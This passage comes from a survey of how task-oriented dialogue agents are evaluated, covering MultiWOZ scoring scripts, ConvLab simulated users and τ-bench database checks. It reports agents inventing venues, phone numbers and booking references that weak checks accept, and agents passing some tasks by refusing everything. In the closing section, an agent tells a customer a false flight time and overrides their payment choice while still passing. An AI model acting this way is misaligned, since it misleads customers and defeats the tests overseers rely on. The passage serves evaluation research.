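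The annotated state can also contain values that came from the wizard. Zang and colleagues show a conversation in which the user asks for a moderately priced British restaurant. The annotated state for that message already contains the name One Seven, although the wizard suggests it only in the next reply. Some tests query the database with the annotated state instead of the agent's own. In such a test, the query returns only One Seven, and any reply with a restaurant placeholder gets credit for finding it.

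### How the rules change the score

When the agent loses the parking condition, its state matches two hotels, Alder House and Birch Lodge, while the goal set contains only Alder House. A script that accepts any overlap between the two sets passes the conversation, but one that requires the offered set to be a subset of the goal set fails it, because Birch Lodge has no parking. The subset rule is safer because the agent might have named either hotel, but it also fails an agent that named only Alder House.

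Scripts also differ in how they decide which domain an offer belongs to. Suppose the user has settled on a hotel and moves on to dinner, and the agent replies that `[name]` serves Thai food. The agent's state tracker, however, still has "hotel" as the current topic. A script that takes the topic from the annotations counts the reply as a restaurant offer. A script that uses the agent's own prediction counts it as a second hotel offer, so the restaurant part of the goal has no offer and the conversation fails.

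Nekvinda and Dušek examined such differences and re-scored 13 systems under conditions as equal as they could make them. Seven were end-to-end systems, and six only chose and worded the replies. The Inform rate of DAMD, one of the older systems, fell from a reported 76.3% to 57.9%. Nekvinda and Dušek concluded that the reported scores could not be compared directly, and released a standard scoring script for later work.

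The rankings were affected as much as the scores. The table shows the MultiWOZ 2.0 scores, in per cent, for three end-to-end systems from 2020 and 2021, both as reported by their developers and after re-scoring.

| System | Inform, reported | Inform, re-scored | Success, reported | Success, re-scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinTL | 84.9 | 73.7 | 74.9 | 65.4 |
| SOLOIST | 85.5 | 82.3 | 72.9 | 72.4 |
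| UBAR | 95.4 | 83.4 | 80.7 | 70.3 |

UBAR's lead over SOLOIST on Inform shrank from ten points to about one. On Success, UBAR went from almost eight points ahead to two points behind.

Zhang and colleagues list both sets of scores in one table, with the reported figures under MultiWOZ 2.0 and the re-scored ones under MultiWOZ 2.2. At least for these three systems, the scoring changed along with the dataset version, but a reader could easily conclude from the table that version 2.2 is much harder.

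Wu and colleagues had found the problem earlier, when they ran two scripts then in use on the same replies. One script came with the original MultiWOZ baseline, and the other with LaRL, a system trained partly by trial and error. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Replies scored | Inform, baseline's script | Inform, LaRL's script | Success, baseline's script | Success, LaRL's script |
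|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiWOZ baseline | 71.3 | 82.5 | 61.0 | 72.9 |
| Human wizards | 75.7 | 90.0 | 67.9 | 82.3 |
| Human wizards, cleaned data | 82.4 | 98.9 | 78.9 | 96.5 |

Switching scripts raises the wizards' Inform rate by more than 14 points on the same conversations. Wu and colleagues traced the difference to how the scripts handle trains. After talking to the developers of both, they judged LaRL's version more reasonable.

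An early leaderboard kept by Budzianowski and colleagues shows how much the scoring script can distort comparisons. It lists an Inform rate of 71.29% for the baseline and 82.78% for LaRL, a gap of more than 11 points. The baseline gets 82.5% when scored with LaRL's script, so nearly all of that gap came from the scoring. LaRL's lead on Success also shrinks, from 18 points to about 6.

The combined score then reverses the order. LaRL has a BLEU score of 12.8 and the baseline 18.9, so under LaRL's script the totals are 12.8 + 0.5 × (82.8 + 79.2) = 93.8 for LaRL and 18.9 + 0.5 × (82.5 + 72.9) = 96.6 for the baseline. The baseline scores higher even though it fails about 60 more of the 1,000 test conversations. Wu and colleagues take LaRL's low BLEU as a sign that its replies read badly, which is a fair reason to mark it down. But a fluent reply also gets a low BLEU score if its wording differs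 from the wizard's, and the weighting does not obviously reflect what a traveller would prefer.

### Errors in the labels and the goals

Zang and colleagues found 3,128 turns with unsupported state values, spread over 948 conversations, about 9% of the dataset. Some of the values are names the wizard had not yet mentioned. Others come from the database and never appear in the conversation. In one case, a user asks for the hospital's address and the annotators add the department "acute medical assessment unit" to the state. Some are typing mistakes, such as a table for 5:00 entered as 15:00. The rest are times that an annotator worked out or rounded, such as a train time of 12:08 entered as 12:15.

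Annotators were also inconsistent. In two similar conversations where a user accepts a train the wizard has offered, one annotator added the train's arrival time to the state and the other didn't. In version 2.1, 51% of the hotel names listed as possible values duplicate another entry under a different spelling, such as "a and b guesthouse" and "a and b guest house". About 21% of all listed values have no exact match in the database.

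An error of this kind affects Inform most when the script uses the state in a query. A misspelt hotel name can return nothing, and a wrong train time can return the wrong trains. Errors in the training data also have an indirect effect, because a system trained on labels that include details from later in the conversation may learn to fill in names the user hasn't heard yet.

Nekvinda and Dušek report another weakness in the goals, some of which appear in both the training and test data. A system may therefore reproduce an outcome from a training conversation with the same goal. The risk is wider for general-purpose language models because the recordings have been public for years. Hudeček and Dušek say they cannot rule out that the models they tested were trained on MultiWOZ.

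Scoring the wizards' own replies is one way to judge the combined effect of the labels and the rules. With Nekvinda and Dušek's script, these replies get 93.7% on Inform and 90.9% on Success. Since the human pairs completed every task, the script fails 63 successful conversations on Inform and 91 on Success. These failures could come from label errors or from users who strayed from their written goals. Either way, a competent clerk would get a Success rate of about 91% with this script, so a system's further gain of two or three points above that is hard to interpret.

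### The first scores for language models

In 2023, Hudeček and Dušek were among the first to apply this kind of scoring to general-purpose language models. They used Nekvinda and Dušek's Success measure on MultiWOZ 2.2 to compare ChatGPT with four open models of 7 to 30 billion parameters. ChatGPT had a Success rate of 31% without examples and 44% with them, compared with 82% for the best system trained for the task. The open models got 3% or 4% without examples, and the best of them, Tk-Instruct, reached 19% with two retrieved examples in each prompt.

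The language models did even worse on BLEU. ChatGPT's best result was 6.8, compared with 19.9 for the best trained system. This gap would have lowered its combined score by about 13 points because its wording differed from the crowd workers'.

Six people with a background in linguistics and language technology then talked to ChatGPT and Tk-Instruct, using randomly chosen MultiWOZ goals. Each model had 25 conversations.

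| | ChatGPT | Tk-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Successful conversations | 76% | 64% |
| Successful parts (one domain each) | 81% | 71% |
| Clarifications or corrections per conversation | 1.08 | 1.68 |
| Information captured correctly | 88% | 66% |

ChatGPT's 76% comes from only 25 conversations, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 57% to 89%, and its lead over Tk-Instruct is three conversations. But both models did far better with live users than on the recordings, and Tk-Instruct's success rate more than tripled. Hudeček and Dušek attribute this to users being able to clarify and correct. A live user who said "no, the north" got a new search, whereas a recorded user's next line stayed the same even after the model made a mistake.

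The human figures could also be too high. The annotators answered three questions, about how many parts had succeeded, how many corrections they had needed, and whether the model had captured what they told it. They were not asked whether the venues existed, so they could have counted a convincing invented hotel as a success.

Hudeček and Dušek also examined roughly 20 failed conversations per model and sorted the errors into two groups. The first group looked fixable with better instructions or more tolerant software, and included badly formatted states, values copied from the user instead of the database's own terms, and names written out where the script expected a placeholder. An agent could therefore fail for giving a correct answer in the wrong format.

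The other errors seemed to come from the models. All five offered venues that weren't in the database in about 10% to 20% of the conversations inspected, or two to four per model. Two of the open models, GPT-NeoXT and OPT-IML, often wrote far more than the reply, including the user's next messages and fragments of computer code. In about a tenth of cases, Tk-Instruct copied the dialogue state from the example in its prompt.

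Hudeček and Dušek looked only at conversations that had failed the automatic test, so the 10% to 20% is not a hallucination rate for these models. Conversations that passed may also have contained invented venues, and the test is least able to detect those.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Zhang and colleagues' DarwinTOD, from January 2026, appears to have the highest published scores on the recordings. Several copies of a language model track the state, choose the action and write the reply, each criticising the previous one's work, and the system revises its written strategies after every training conversation. The user's messages come from the dataset. With GPT-5.1, the results in per cent (BLEU in points) were:

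| MultiWOZ version | Inform | Success | BLEU | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 99.1 | 96.2 | 22.9 | 120.6 |
| 2.1 | 99.4 | 96.5 | 22.2 | 120.1 |
| 2.2 | 96.5 | 90.1 | 22.0 | 115.3 |

It is unclear whether these scores come from the standard script. Zhang and colleagues say they use the same measures as AgentTOD, an earlier system, and define Success as answering all the user's constraints, which differs slightly from the usual definition. A change of script between the columns, as with UBAR, could explain the drop on version 2.2, but the annotations also differ.

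If the 2.2 figures do come from the standard script, DarwinTOD scores higher than the human wizards on Inform (96.5% against 93.7%) and about the same on Success (90.1% against 90.9%). This doesn't mean DarwinTOD would serve travellers better than a person. The wizards completed every task, so an agent can outscore them only by passing conversations in which the script failed a wizard who had completed the task.

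Much of the score also comes from learning from this dataset's training conversations. With a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, the full system scored 98.3% on Inform and 92.9% on Success on MultiWOZ 2.0. When Zhang and colleagues turned off the revision of strategies, Inform fell to 75.3% and Success to 71.0%. The revisions use feedback on whether each training conversation succeeded, so they may teach the system patterns specific to MultiWOZ as well as better ways to book a hotel. Goals that appear in both the training and test data could also help it.

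*Collaborative and Proactive Management of Task-Oriented Conversations* reports an even higher result for a GPT-4o system, 100% on both Inform and Success, but its test is much easier. The test leaves out every conversation that covers more than one domain at a time. The system shows the user everything the database holds on all the matching venues, so a conversation that passes Inform also passes Success. The test also replaces the written user goal with the annotated state at the last recorded message the system processed, so an agent that stops early is judged only on what the user had said by then. The conversation about the Ashley Hotel, in which the agent ended the dialogue when the user asked for an address, would pass under this scoring.

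Other work uses the name Success for a different measure. In *MAC* (2025), which studies agents that ask clarifying questions, a GPT-4o judge decides whether the agent's final response meets every requirement in the goal, including booking details such as the number of people. The "Success Rate" is the average of these verdicts on MultiWOZ 2.4 over five runs. Because the judge reads real names, it could in principle mark Elm Court as an error, which the standard script can't do. Its scores aren't comparable with corpus Success, however. *Empowering LLMs in Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2025) reports the traditional scores on MultiWOZ 2.2 and also counts distinct words and three-word sequences to measure how varied the replies are.

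Baidya and colleagues used corpus Success to check their GPT-4o judge, which grades individual turns, because they had no correct grades to compare it with. They split the conversations by Nekvinda and Dušek's Success measure, and those that passed had significantly higher average grades on every scale. This is some evidence that the judge's grades reflect quality, but a difference in averages doesn't show that the judge is right about a given conversation. It also can't show that the judge detects invented names, because the Success measure doesn't detect them.

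*Building Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems via Instruction Guidance without Annotated Data* (Gao and Choi, 2026) replaces the recording with a simulated user that reveals a detail only when the agent asks for it. GALAXY, an older system trained on MultiWOZ, has published Success rates of 85.3% on the MultiWOZ 2.0 recordings and 75.7% on the 2.2 recordings. With the simulated user, it fulfilled only 36.7% of the requests that the wizard had fulfilled in the matching recording. Gemma 4, a general-purpose model with no training on the task, fulfilled 76.4%.

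The two percentages aren't directly comparable, since Gao and Choi count single requests and the corpus measure counts whole conversations. The ranking is still striking, because systems trained like GALAXY were far ahead of language models without such training on the recorded conversations. Part of the change must be due to better models, as Gemma 4 is three years newer than the ChatGPT that Hudeček and Dušek tested. But GALAXY hasn't changed. It had learned to continue conversations that a competent wizard had guided, and here it had to get the details from the user on its own.

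## Complete, Book and Success in simulated conversations

Gao and Choi's test is one of several live evaluations that follow the same basic procedure. The tester selects a user goal, has a program play a user with that goal, and scores the log when the conversation ends. Unlike a recorded user, a simulated user can respond to what the agent wrote.

Much of this work uses ConvLab, which supplies the goals, the simulated users, the MultiWOZ database and the scoring program. *ConvLab-3* (Zhu, Geishauser and colleagues, 2022) describes the third version, but many published scores come from ConvLab-2.

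### Two kinds of simulated user

An agenda-based simulator follows hand-written rules. It turns the goal into a stack of things to say and works down the stack. If the agent asks about parking, the simulator puts the answer on top. If the agent gives the phone number, the simulator removes that request. In ConvLab-2's standard set-up, a small language model translates the agent's reply into dialogue acts. Rules then choose the user's next act, and fixed templates put it into words.

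The newer kind of user simulator is a language model with written instructions. *In-Context Learning User Simulators for Task-Oriented Dialog Systems* (Terragni, Filipavicius and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-3.5 and two smaller models a description of the customer's role, two example conversations with their goals, and a new goal. After each turn, the latest messages were added to the prompt and the model wrote the customer's next line.

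This method needs no rules or training, and it produces more varied language than the rule-based simulator. Over 200 conversations, GPT-3.5 used about 870 different words as the user, compared with 527 for the rule-based simulator and 919 for human users in a sample of the same size.

With either kind, the scoring program works from dialogue acts rather than sentences. If the model that extracts the acts gets them wrong, the score can be wrong even though the user and the agent both behaved correctly.

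### What the three measures check

The toolkit's front page, ConvLab-2's *convlab 2*, defines the main measures:

- **Complete:** whether the simulated user's goal is finished. The agenda simulator decides this itself.
- **Book:** how far the booked venues satisfy the user's constraints.
- **Success:** whether the agent has answered all the user's requests and the booked venues satisfy the constraints.

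A separate program, the evaluator, works out Book and Success from the log. (ConvLab also has an "Inform" score, but it measures the precision and recall of requested facts and has little to do with the Inform rate on recorded conversations.)

The evaluator identifies a booking by its reference number. ConvLab-2's code accepts only eight-digit references and treats the number as a position in the database, counting from zero. In the hotel example, 00000000 would mean Alder House and 00000001 Birch Lodge. A reference such as AS5SBC8P, which the wizard gave in the recorded train booking, would not count as a booking. This check catches many false commitments that corpus Success misses, although an agent that made up 00000000 would get credit for booking Alder House.

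Two details of the code can distort the result. The code counts only the first valid reference in each domain, so an agent that books the wrong hotel and then corrects itself is still scored on the wrong hotel. It also counts a taxi as booked as soon as the agent names a car.

The check on requested facts is weaker because the code tests whether an answer has the right form, not whether it is true. Any 11-digit number passes as a hotel's phone number, and for restaurants the code doesn't count the digits. An agent can therefore invent a phone number and still pass Success.

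Success also does not cover every detail of a booking. The evaluator copies the booked hotel's row from the database, and that row has no day, party size or length of stay. A related evaluator in *metrics.py*, written by the developer truthless, shows the full calculation. It counts how many of the goal's search conditions, such as area and price range, the booked venue meets, and ignores the booking details. An agent could book Alder House from Saturday instead of Friday and still receive a full score. Trains are a partial exception because each train's row includes the day.

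A later version of the toolkit added a "strict" Success. The code change *complete rate is now also evaluated by multiwoz_evaluator and not user* (Geishauser, 2022) gives a strict pass only to conversations that pass both ordinary Success and a check on booking constraints. In MultiWOZ, these constraints are details such as the day and the number of people, so the conversation with the Saturday booking should fail strict Success. A paper that reports "Success" from ConvLab therefore needs to state which of the two it used.

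Success can also be higher than Book. In *update README, unfinished*, the ConvLab developer zqwerty lists results for 1,000 simulated conversations per system, and one system has a Book rate of 17.6% and a Success rate of 35.9%. This is probably because some goals involve no booking, so those conversations have no Book score but can still pass Success on their requests alone.

### One conversation that is complete but not successful

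Suppose a simulated user's goal is to find a cheap hotel in the north with parking, get its phone number, and book a room for two people for three nights from Friday.

1. The user states all three search conditions. The agent loses the parking condition and offers Birch Lodge as a cheap hotel in the north.
2. The offer doesn't mention parking, so the user has nothing to object to and asks for the phone number. The agent gives the correct number for Birch Lodge.
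3. The user asks for the room, and the agent replies with the reference 00000001.
4. The simulator has a phone number and a reference, and its stack is empty. It ends the conversation and marks the goal as Complete.
5. The evaluator looks up the reference and finds Birch Lodge, which meets two of the three conditions. By truthless's formula, Book is 2/3, or 0.67.
6. Every request has an answer, but Success requires a Book score of 1, so the conversation fails.

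The next table changes one thing at a time, on the assumption that the simulated user doesn't notice the error and the strict check covers the day.

| What the agent does | Complete | Book | Success | Strict Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books Alder House as requested | Pass | 1 | Pass | Pass |
| Books Birch Lodge, as above | Pass | 0.67 | Fail | Fail |
| Books Alder House from Saturday | Pass | 1 | Pass | Fail |
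| Books Alder House but gives a false 11-digit phone number | Pass | 1 | Pass | Pass |
| Makes no booking and invents the reference AB12CD34 | Depends on the version | 0 | Fail | Fail |

### Complete has several meanings

The last row depends on the version because Geishauser's change also moved the decision about Complete from the simulator to the evaluator. Since then, Complete has meant that every required booking exists and every request has an answer, whether or not the bookings meet the user's constraints. An invented reference no longer helps a conversation pass Complete, and any conversation that passes Success also passes Complete.

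Terragni and colleagues use a third definition, in which a conversation is complete if every booking slot in the goal has a value, right or wrong. A conversation in which the agent booked Alder House but never gave the phone number would be complete by this definition but not by Geishauser's.

The reported results don't quite fit these definitions. As defined, Success requires every value to match, and a missing value can't match, so Success should never exceed Complete. But with FLAN-T5, a small model, simulating the user, Success was 15% and Complete was 12%, so the code can't have computed exactly what the definitions describe.

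Zhao and colleagues report a similar result from a test where every system learned from scratch with very little data. Success was higher than Complete for the version of their system built on Qwen-14B (12.2% and 11.1%) and for the Qwen-7B version (10.3% and 9.8%). Complete was higher for the other seven systems. Some successful conversations in this test were therefore not counted as complete, so subtracting Success from Complete doesn't give the share of conversations that finished with a wrong booking or a missing fact.

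A large difference can still be a useful warning. Zhao and colleagues trained a system without a language model, using a trial-and-error method called DQN. It had a Complete rate of 70.9% but a Success rate of only 31.2%. Reporting only the Complete rate would have made the system look more than twice as good.

### When the simulated user makes the mistake

Terragni and colleagues tested one agent, the best in ConvLab-2, with several simulated users. The table gives the results in per cent. The language models in the last two rows had randomly chosen example conversations in their instructions.

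| Simulated user | Complete | Book | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules with fixed templates | 93 | 85 | 83 |
| Rules with wording from a trained model | 86 | 75 | 60 |
| GPT-3.5 | 41 | 58 | 30 |
| FLAN-T5 | 12 | 28 | 15 |

Every row uses the same agent. Changing only how the rule-based user words its messages lowered Success by 23 points. The agent's language-understanding component was trained on MultiWOZ and had trouble with unfamiliar phrasing, including ordinary questions such as "How much is it?"

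When this component extracted nothing from a message, the agent said goodbye. GPT-3.5 and the other models sometimes responded by ending the conversation before they had reached their goal. Blame for such a failure is hard to assign, because the agent misunderstood a plain question, but a real customer who still had no hotel would probably have asked again.

Other failures were clearly the simulator's. One simulated user turned down Chinese food, although nothing in the goal ruled it out. An agent that obeyed this invented objection could lose marks for following the user's instructions. Some simulated users repeated the same message or began to answer as the assistant.

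In *Reliable LLM-based User Simulator for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, Sekulić, Terragni and colleagues (2024) counted these faults and compared FLAN-T5 with DAUS, a Llama-2 model they had trained on 2,500 MultiWOZ conversations. Three annotators from their company read 45 conversations for each simulator, and the majority decided each label.

| Problem | FLAN-T5 as user | DAUS as user |
|---|---|---|
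| Simulator hallucinates | 73% | 36% |
| Simulator repeats itself | 69% | 6% |
| Goal left incomplete | 78% | 53% |
| Agent misunderstands a message | 60% | 40% |
| Agent forces the conversation to end | 27% | 27% |

The hallucinations also differed in severity. FLAN-T5 made up taxi times or referred to a restaurant never mentioned before, and the conversation often couldn't recover. DAUS mostly asked for facts outside its goal, such as an extra phone number, which doesn't necessarily prevent a correct booking. Counting both kinds of error as "hallucination" understates how much better DAUS was.

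Even with DAUS, the agent's Success rate was only 29%. The agent caused some of the remaining failures. In one conversation, the user reported a robbery, and the agent thanked them for using its services. When the user added that it had happened at 9:10, the agent asked where they would like to travel.

The test software also wrongly ended the conversation whenever the user expressed thanks, so a user who said "Thanks for booking my flight. I also need a hotel" would never get the hotel. Sekulić and colleagues removed this rule and reran the earlier experiments. With GPT-3.5 as the user, Success fell from about 30% to 19%. They had also switched to a newer version of GPT-3.5, so the drop doesn't show the effect of removing the rule.

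In clem:todd, Kranti and colleagues treat the conversation as a game between two players, the simulated user and the agent. A central controller passes messages between them and handles the database. Researchers can therefore swap one player and keep everything else the same, which makes it easier to tell which player caused a failure. But a malformed call also ends the game early. If an agent leaves out a bracket in its first search, it fails the task, and the log doesn't show whether it would have found a suitable hotel.

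Simulators built on more capable language models still drift from their goals, especially when they have several things to achieve in a limited number of turns. GPT-4o, for example, did not mention about a third of the goal values when Xu and colleagues had it play the user.

### Training and testing with the same simulator

A simulator can also make an agent look better than it is. In 2022, systems trained by trial and error with a new simulated user scored nearly 98% on both Inform and Success in live tests on MultiWOZ.

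But an agent trained with a simulator can adapt to that simulator's particular behaviour. To measure the effect, Zhu and colleagues trained the same kind of agent with three simulated users and tested each agent with all three. The simulated users were ABUS, which follows rules, and TUS and GenTUS, which learned from recorded conversations. The table gives strict Success in per cent.

| Trained with | Tested with ABUS | Tested with TUS | Tested with GenTUS |
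|---|---|---|---|
| ABUS | 93 | 71 | 56 |
| TUS | 87 | 79 | 59 |
| GenTUS | 89 | 86 | 63 |

The agent trained with ABUS scored 93% when tested with ABUS but only 56% with GenTUS. It was the best of the three agents when tested with ABUS and the worst with either of the other two simulators. A high score with one simulator could therefore reflect how well the agent matches that simulator more than how well it serves travellers.

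There were other reasons to doubt the 98%. Terragni and colleagues could not get results comparable to the published ones when they tried the simulator behind it and GenTUS. The developers of the 98% system proposed extra scores for fluency and coherence, because Inform and Success don't measure the quality of the replies. An agent could reach a high rate by putting a venue's address, postcode and phone number into every message. Zhu and colleagues recommend counting how many pieces of information an agent gives in each turn, since a simulator can handle an amount that would confuse a person.

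### Simulated users compared with people

Zhao and colleagues tested nine systems with simulated and human users. The table shows results for five of them, in per cent. PPO learns only by trial and error, GALAXY and GDP-Zero use language models, and CAPID specialises in tracking the dialogue state. The last row is the best version of Zhao and colleagues' own system, which uses Qwen-14B.

| System | MultiWOZ, Complete | MultiWOZ, Success | MultiWOZ, human success | Frames, Complete | Frames, Success | Frames, human success |
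|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 49.1 | 38.2 | 28.5 | 60.3 | 42.4 | 26.2 |
| GALAXY | 60.3 | 52.2 | 38.8 | 58.1 | 49.8 | 36.1 |
| CAPID | 68.2 | 58.8 | 40.6 | 67.0 | 57.8 | 39.3 |
| GDP-Zero | 70.3 | 60.2 | 41.2 | 72.2 | 58.9 | 39.0 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 80.1 | 72.1 | 51.2 | 80.6 | 72.4 | 50.6 |

Zhao and colleagues' system came first on every measure in the table. In simulated Success, it led the next-best system by about 12 points on MultiWOZ and 13.5 on Frames. They describe the improvement on Frames as notably larger and attribute this to the tighter links between the parts of a trip, but the two leads differ by only about 1.5 points.

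The choice between Complete and Success matters for the weaker systems. On Frames, PPO finished more goals than GALAXY (60.3% against 58.1%) but succeeded less often (42.4% against 49.8%). If the measures worked there as they do on MultiWOZ, PPO more often left its simulated users satisfied with a booking or an answer that failed the Success check. But ConvLab-2's documentation doesn't list Frames among its supported datasets, so Zhao and colleagues must have adapted the toolkit to it and may have changed the scoring rules in the process.

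Every system did worse with human users. The best one fell by 21 points on MultiWOZ and 22 on Frames, and succeeded in only about half of its conversations. Zhao and colleagues both trained and tested their system in ConvLab-2, and results from Zhu and colleagues suggest that this alone could explain part of the fall.

For these systems, the simulator was a fair guide to which would do better with people, but a poor guide to how often a traveller would succeed. On MultiWOZ, all nine systems ranked in the same order with people as with the simulator. On Frames, only CAPID and GDP-Zero changed places, and less than half a point separated them in the human test.

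Part of the difference comes from how each test defined success. In the simulated test, a program compared the log with the goal. In the human test, 30 annotators received goals from ConvLab's generator and judged whether the agent had completed the task. They could abandon a conversation that was making no progress, which counted as a failure. An annotator could therefore fail an agent that would eventually have made the right booking, or pass one after believing a phone number it had invented.

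The number of human conversations is also unclear. Each annotator held three per dataset, which makes 90. If these were split equally among the nine systems, each system had ten, and its success rate would have to be a multiple of 10%. If every annotator instead held three conversations with each system, each rate would be a whole number of conversations out of 90. The published figure of 51.24% fits neither reading, since 46 out of 90 is 51.1% and 47 out of 90 is 52.2%, so a reliable margin of error can't be calculated for these results.

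People don't always give lower scores than automatic tests, as Hudeček and Dušek's live users showed. Elizabeth and colleagues also found that their GPT-3.5 agent's results differed between simulated and human users. It succeeded far less often than the best trained systems with simulated users, but the gap was smaller with human users. They were also more satisfied with it than with the comparison system, even though it completed fewer of their tasks. Elizabeth and colleagues attribute this satisfaction mainly to the agent's natural and confident wording, which would also make a false booking confirmation more convincing.

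## Checking the final database and the steps taken

A customer may accept a confident but false confirmation, whereas a program can detect the error by looking for the reservation in the database. Tests in the τ-bench family rely on this check. For the original version, Yao and colleagues wrote 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks, each with an expected final state of the database.

### Scoring an airline conversation

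Cao, Driouich and Thomas, who work for the travel-technology company Amadeus, describe one of the airline tasks in *Beyond Task Completion*. A customer called Aarav Garcia has a business-class reservation from Atlanta to Philadelphia on 23 May and wants the cheapest economy seats on the following day. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench: Airline* (2026), a results page kept by a company that sells access to many models, explains how a program scores such a conversation:

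1. The agent starts with the database, the airline's policy and a set of tools. A language model plays the customer.
2. The agent finds flights and calls a tool that changes the reservation in its copy of the database.
3. When the conversation ends, the program takes a fresh copy and runs the answer key on it. The key is a list of tool calls that solve the task. Here it moves the reservation to flights HAT110 and HAT172 on 24 May, in economy, with Garcia's gift card as the payment method.
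4. The program computes a hash of each database, a short code that changes if any entry changes, and compares the two.
5. It searches the agent's messages for any text the task requires, such as a total price.

The score is the product of two numbers, each of which is 0 or 1:

reward = database match × required text present

An agent scores 0 if it books the wrong day or adds an unwanted bag to an otherwise correct booking. ConvLab's ordinary Success measure would miss both errors. The order of the agent's searches doesn't affect its score, because searches leave the database unchanged.

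The text check is cruder because the program looks for an exact string. In another task, GPT-4o-mini correctly downgraded five reservations but told the customer that this saved $14,965 instead of $23,553, so it rightly failed. An agent that gave the saving as "$23,552.50" would also fail, because that answer doesn't contain the string "23553".

Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, added a telecoms domain where the customer also has tools, such as one that switches off a phone's airplane mode. They also allowed more kinds of check. Scoring can depend on whether a particular condition holds in the final state, whether the agent made a certain statement, or whether every call in the answer key appears in the log. *T1-Bench* (2026) uses simulated customers and working tools for conversations that span several domains and include bookings, changes and cancellations.

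### pass^k: succeeding every time

An airline's agent handles the same kind of request many times, so one success says little about how it will do on the next attempt. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

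If an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs, its estimated chance of succeeding in one attempt is 6/8, or 75%. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight runs, and 15 of them contain only successes, so pass^4, the estimated chance that four attempts all succeed, is 15/70, or 21%. Raising 75% to the fourth power would give 32%, but this method gives estimates that are too high on average when the 75% is itself estimated from a few runs.

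A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. In the same example, pass@4 is 100%, because only two runs failed and any four must include a success. Pass@k suits work where someone can pick the best attempt, so it is a poor guide to an agent whose actions take effect right away, such as one that cancels flights.

In the original tests in 2024, models such as GPT-4o solved under half the tasks, and pass^8 in retail was below 25%, according to Future AGI's *tau bench explained*. In later tests by Cao and colleagues, GPT-5 succeeded in 60% of airline runs and had a pass^4 of 44%. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, pass^4 would have been about 13% (0.6⁴), so its successes must have been concentrated on tasks it solved nearly every time.

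### Scores in 2026

OpenRouter last ran the airline tasks on 20 November 2026. Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, ran Claude Haiku 5.5 once on all 50 airline tasks. Two sites that collect published results, AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail* and LLM Reference's *tau-bench*, list retail scores and the results for Kolibri-1, a model from the German company Aleph Alpha.

| Domain | Model | Tasks passed | Source and date |
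|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 88% | Sikaroudi, October 2026 |
| Airline | GPT-5.1 | 80.0% | OpenRouter, November 2026 |
| Airline | Qwen3.5 397B | 79.5% | OpenRouter, November 2026 |
| Airline | Kolibri-1 | 76.7% | LLM Reference, October 2026 |
| Retail | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% | AnotherWrapper, August 2026 |
| Retail | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7% | AnotherWrapper, August 2026 |
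| Retail | Kolibri-1 | 69.9% | LLM Reference, October 2026 |

These figures don't give a reliable ranking. Claude Haiku's 88% comes from 50 conversations, so its margin of error is about nine points either way. Sikaroudi simulated the customer with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenRouter with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and changing the simulated customer shifts the scores. The top 39 of OpenRouter's 141 entries are within five points of each other, and many entries vary by one to four points between runs. OpenRouter uses the test mainly to compare the companies that host the models rather than the models themselves.

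An agent can also pass some airline tasks simply by refusing every request. The correct response in these tasks is to refuse, so the answer key is empty and the agent passes if the database stays unchanged. OpenRouter gives the example of a customer who wants to cancel a ticket that the policy says can't be cancelled. GPT-4o-mini refused in one run and passed. In another run, it cancelled the ticket, promised a $208 refund and failed. An agent that transferred every customer to a human would also have passed this task each time.

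### Faults in the tasks

According to Princeton's *Benchmark*, a leaderboard page for the original airline tasks, 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults, including incorrect answer keys, contradictions with the policy and ambiguous descriptions. *SABER* (2025) gives a retail example in which the customer asks to pay "with the credit card" but has several on file, and the agent fails if it picks a different card from the one in the answer key.

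Faulty tasks don't always lower a score. The most accurate agent on Princeton's page passed 58.8% of the 50 original airline tasks, or 29.4 on average. Only 26 of the tasks have no known fault, so the agent must have passed some faulty ones. Princeton now bases its main results on those 26.

*τ³-Bench* (2026), from Sierra, the company that maintains the benchmark, includes corrections to the airline, retail and telecoms tasks. Many came from an audit at Amazon, and Future AGI reports more than 75 fixes in total. Scores on the 2024 tasks are therefore not directly comparable with scores on the corrected ones, even if both papers call the test "τ-bench airline".

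Sierra also added a voice version with accents, background noise and interruptions. Voice agents succeeded on 26% to 38% of tasks under these conditions, compared with about 85% for text agents that reason before they reply. Many failed at the start of the call, because an agent that mishears one letter of a name or confirmation code can't find the customer's account.

### What a matching database can hide

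Kimi-K2-Thinking passed the Garcia task in one of Cao and colleagues' runs by making exactly the change in the answer key. But it told the customer that flight HAT172 left at 5 pm, when the tool result gave 11 pm. Cao and colleagues warn of a six-hour wait at the airport. HAT172 is the second leg, from New York to Philadelphia, so Garcia would have discovered the error partway through the trip and arrived around midnight instead of in the early evening.

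The customer had also asked for the refund to go to a travel certificate. The tool rejected this, and the agent used the gift card without asking. The database matched because the key specified the gift card.

Cao and colleagues call such a run a "corrupt success", meaning that the benchmark passes it although the agent broke a rule or misinformed the customer on the way. They kept a pass only if the run also met six conditions, as judged by GPT-5:

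- **Policy compliance:** the agent's actions follow the airline's rules.
- **Policy faithfulness:** what the agent tells the customer about the rules is correct.
- **Execution consistency:** the agent has done what it says it has done, and reports what it does.
- **Data faithfulness:** prices, times and other details match the tool results.
- **Intent adherence:** the agent respects the customer's stated wishes.
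- **Question fulfilment:** the agent answers each direct question or explains why it can't.

The evaluation covered three models, with four runs per task. The "overturned" column below shows the fall in the success rate divided by the original rate.

| Domain and model | Success | Success with all six conditions | Passes overturned | pass^4 | pass^4 with all six conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
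| Airline, GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Airline, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
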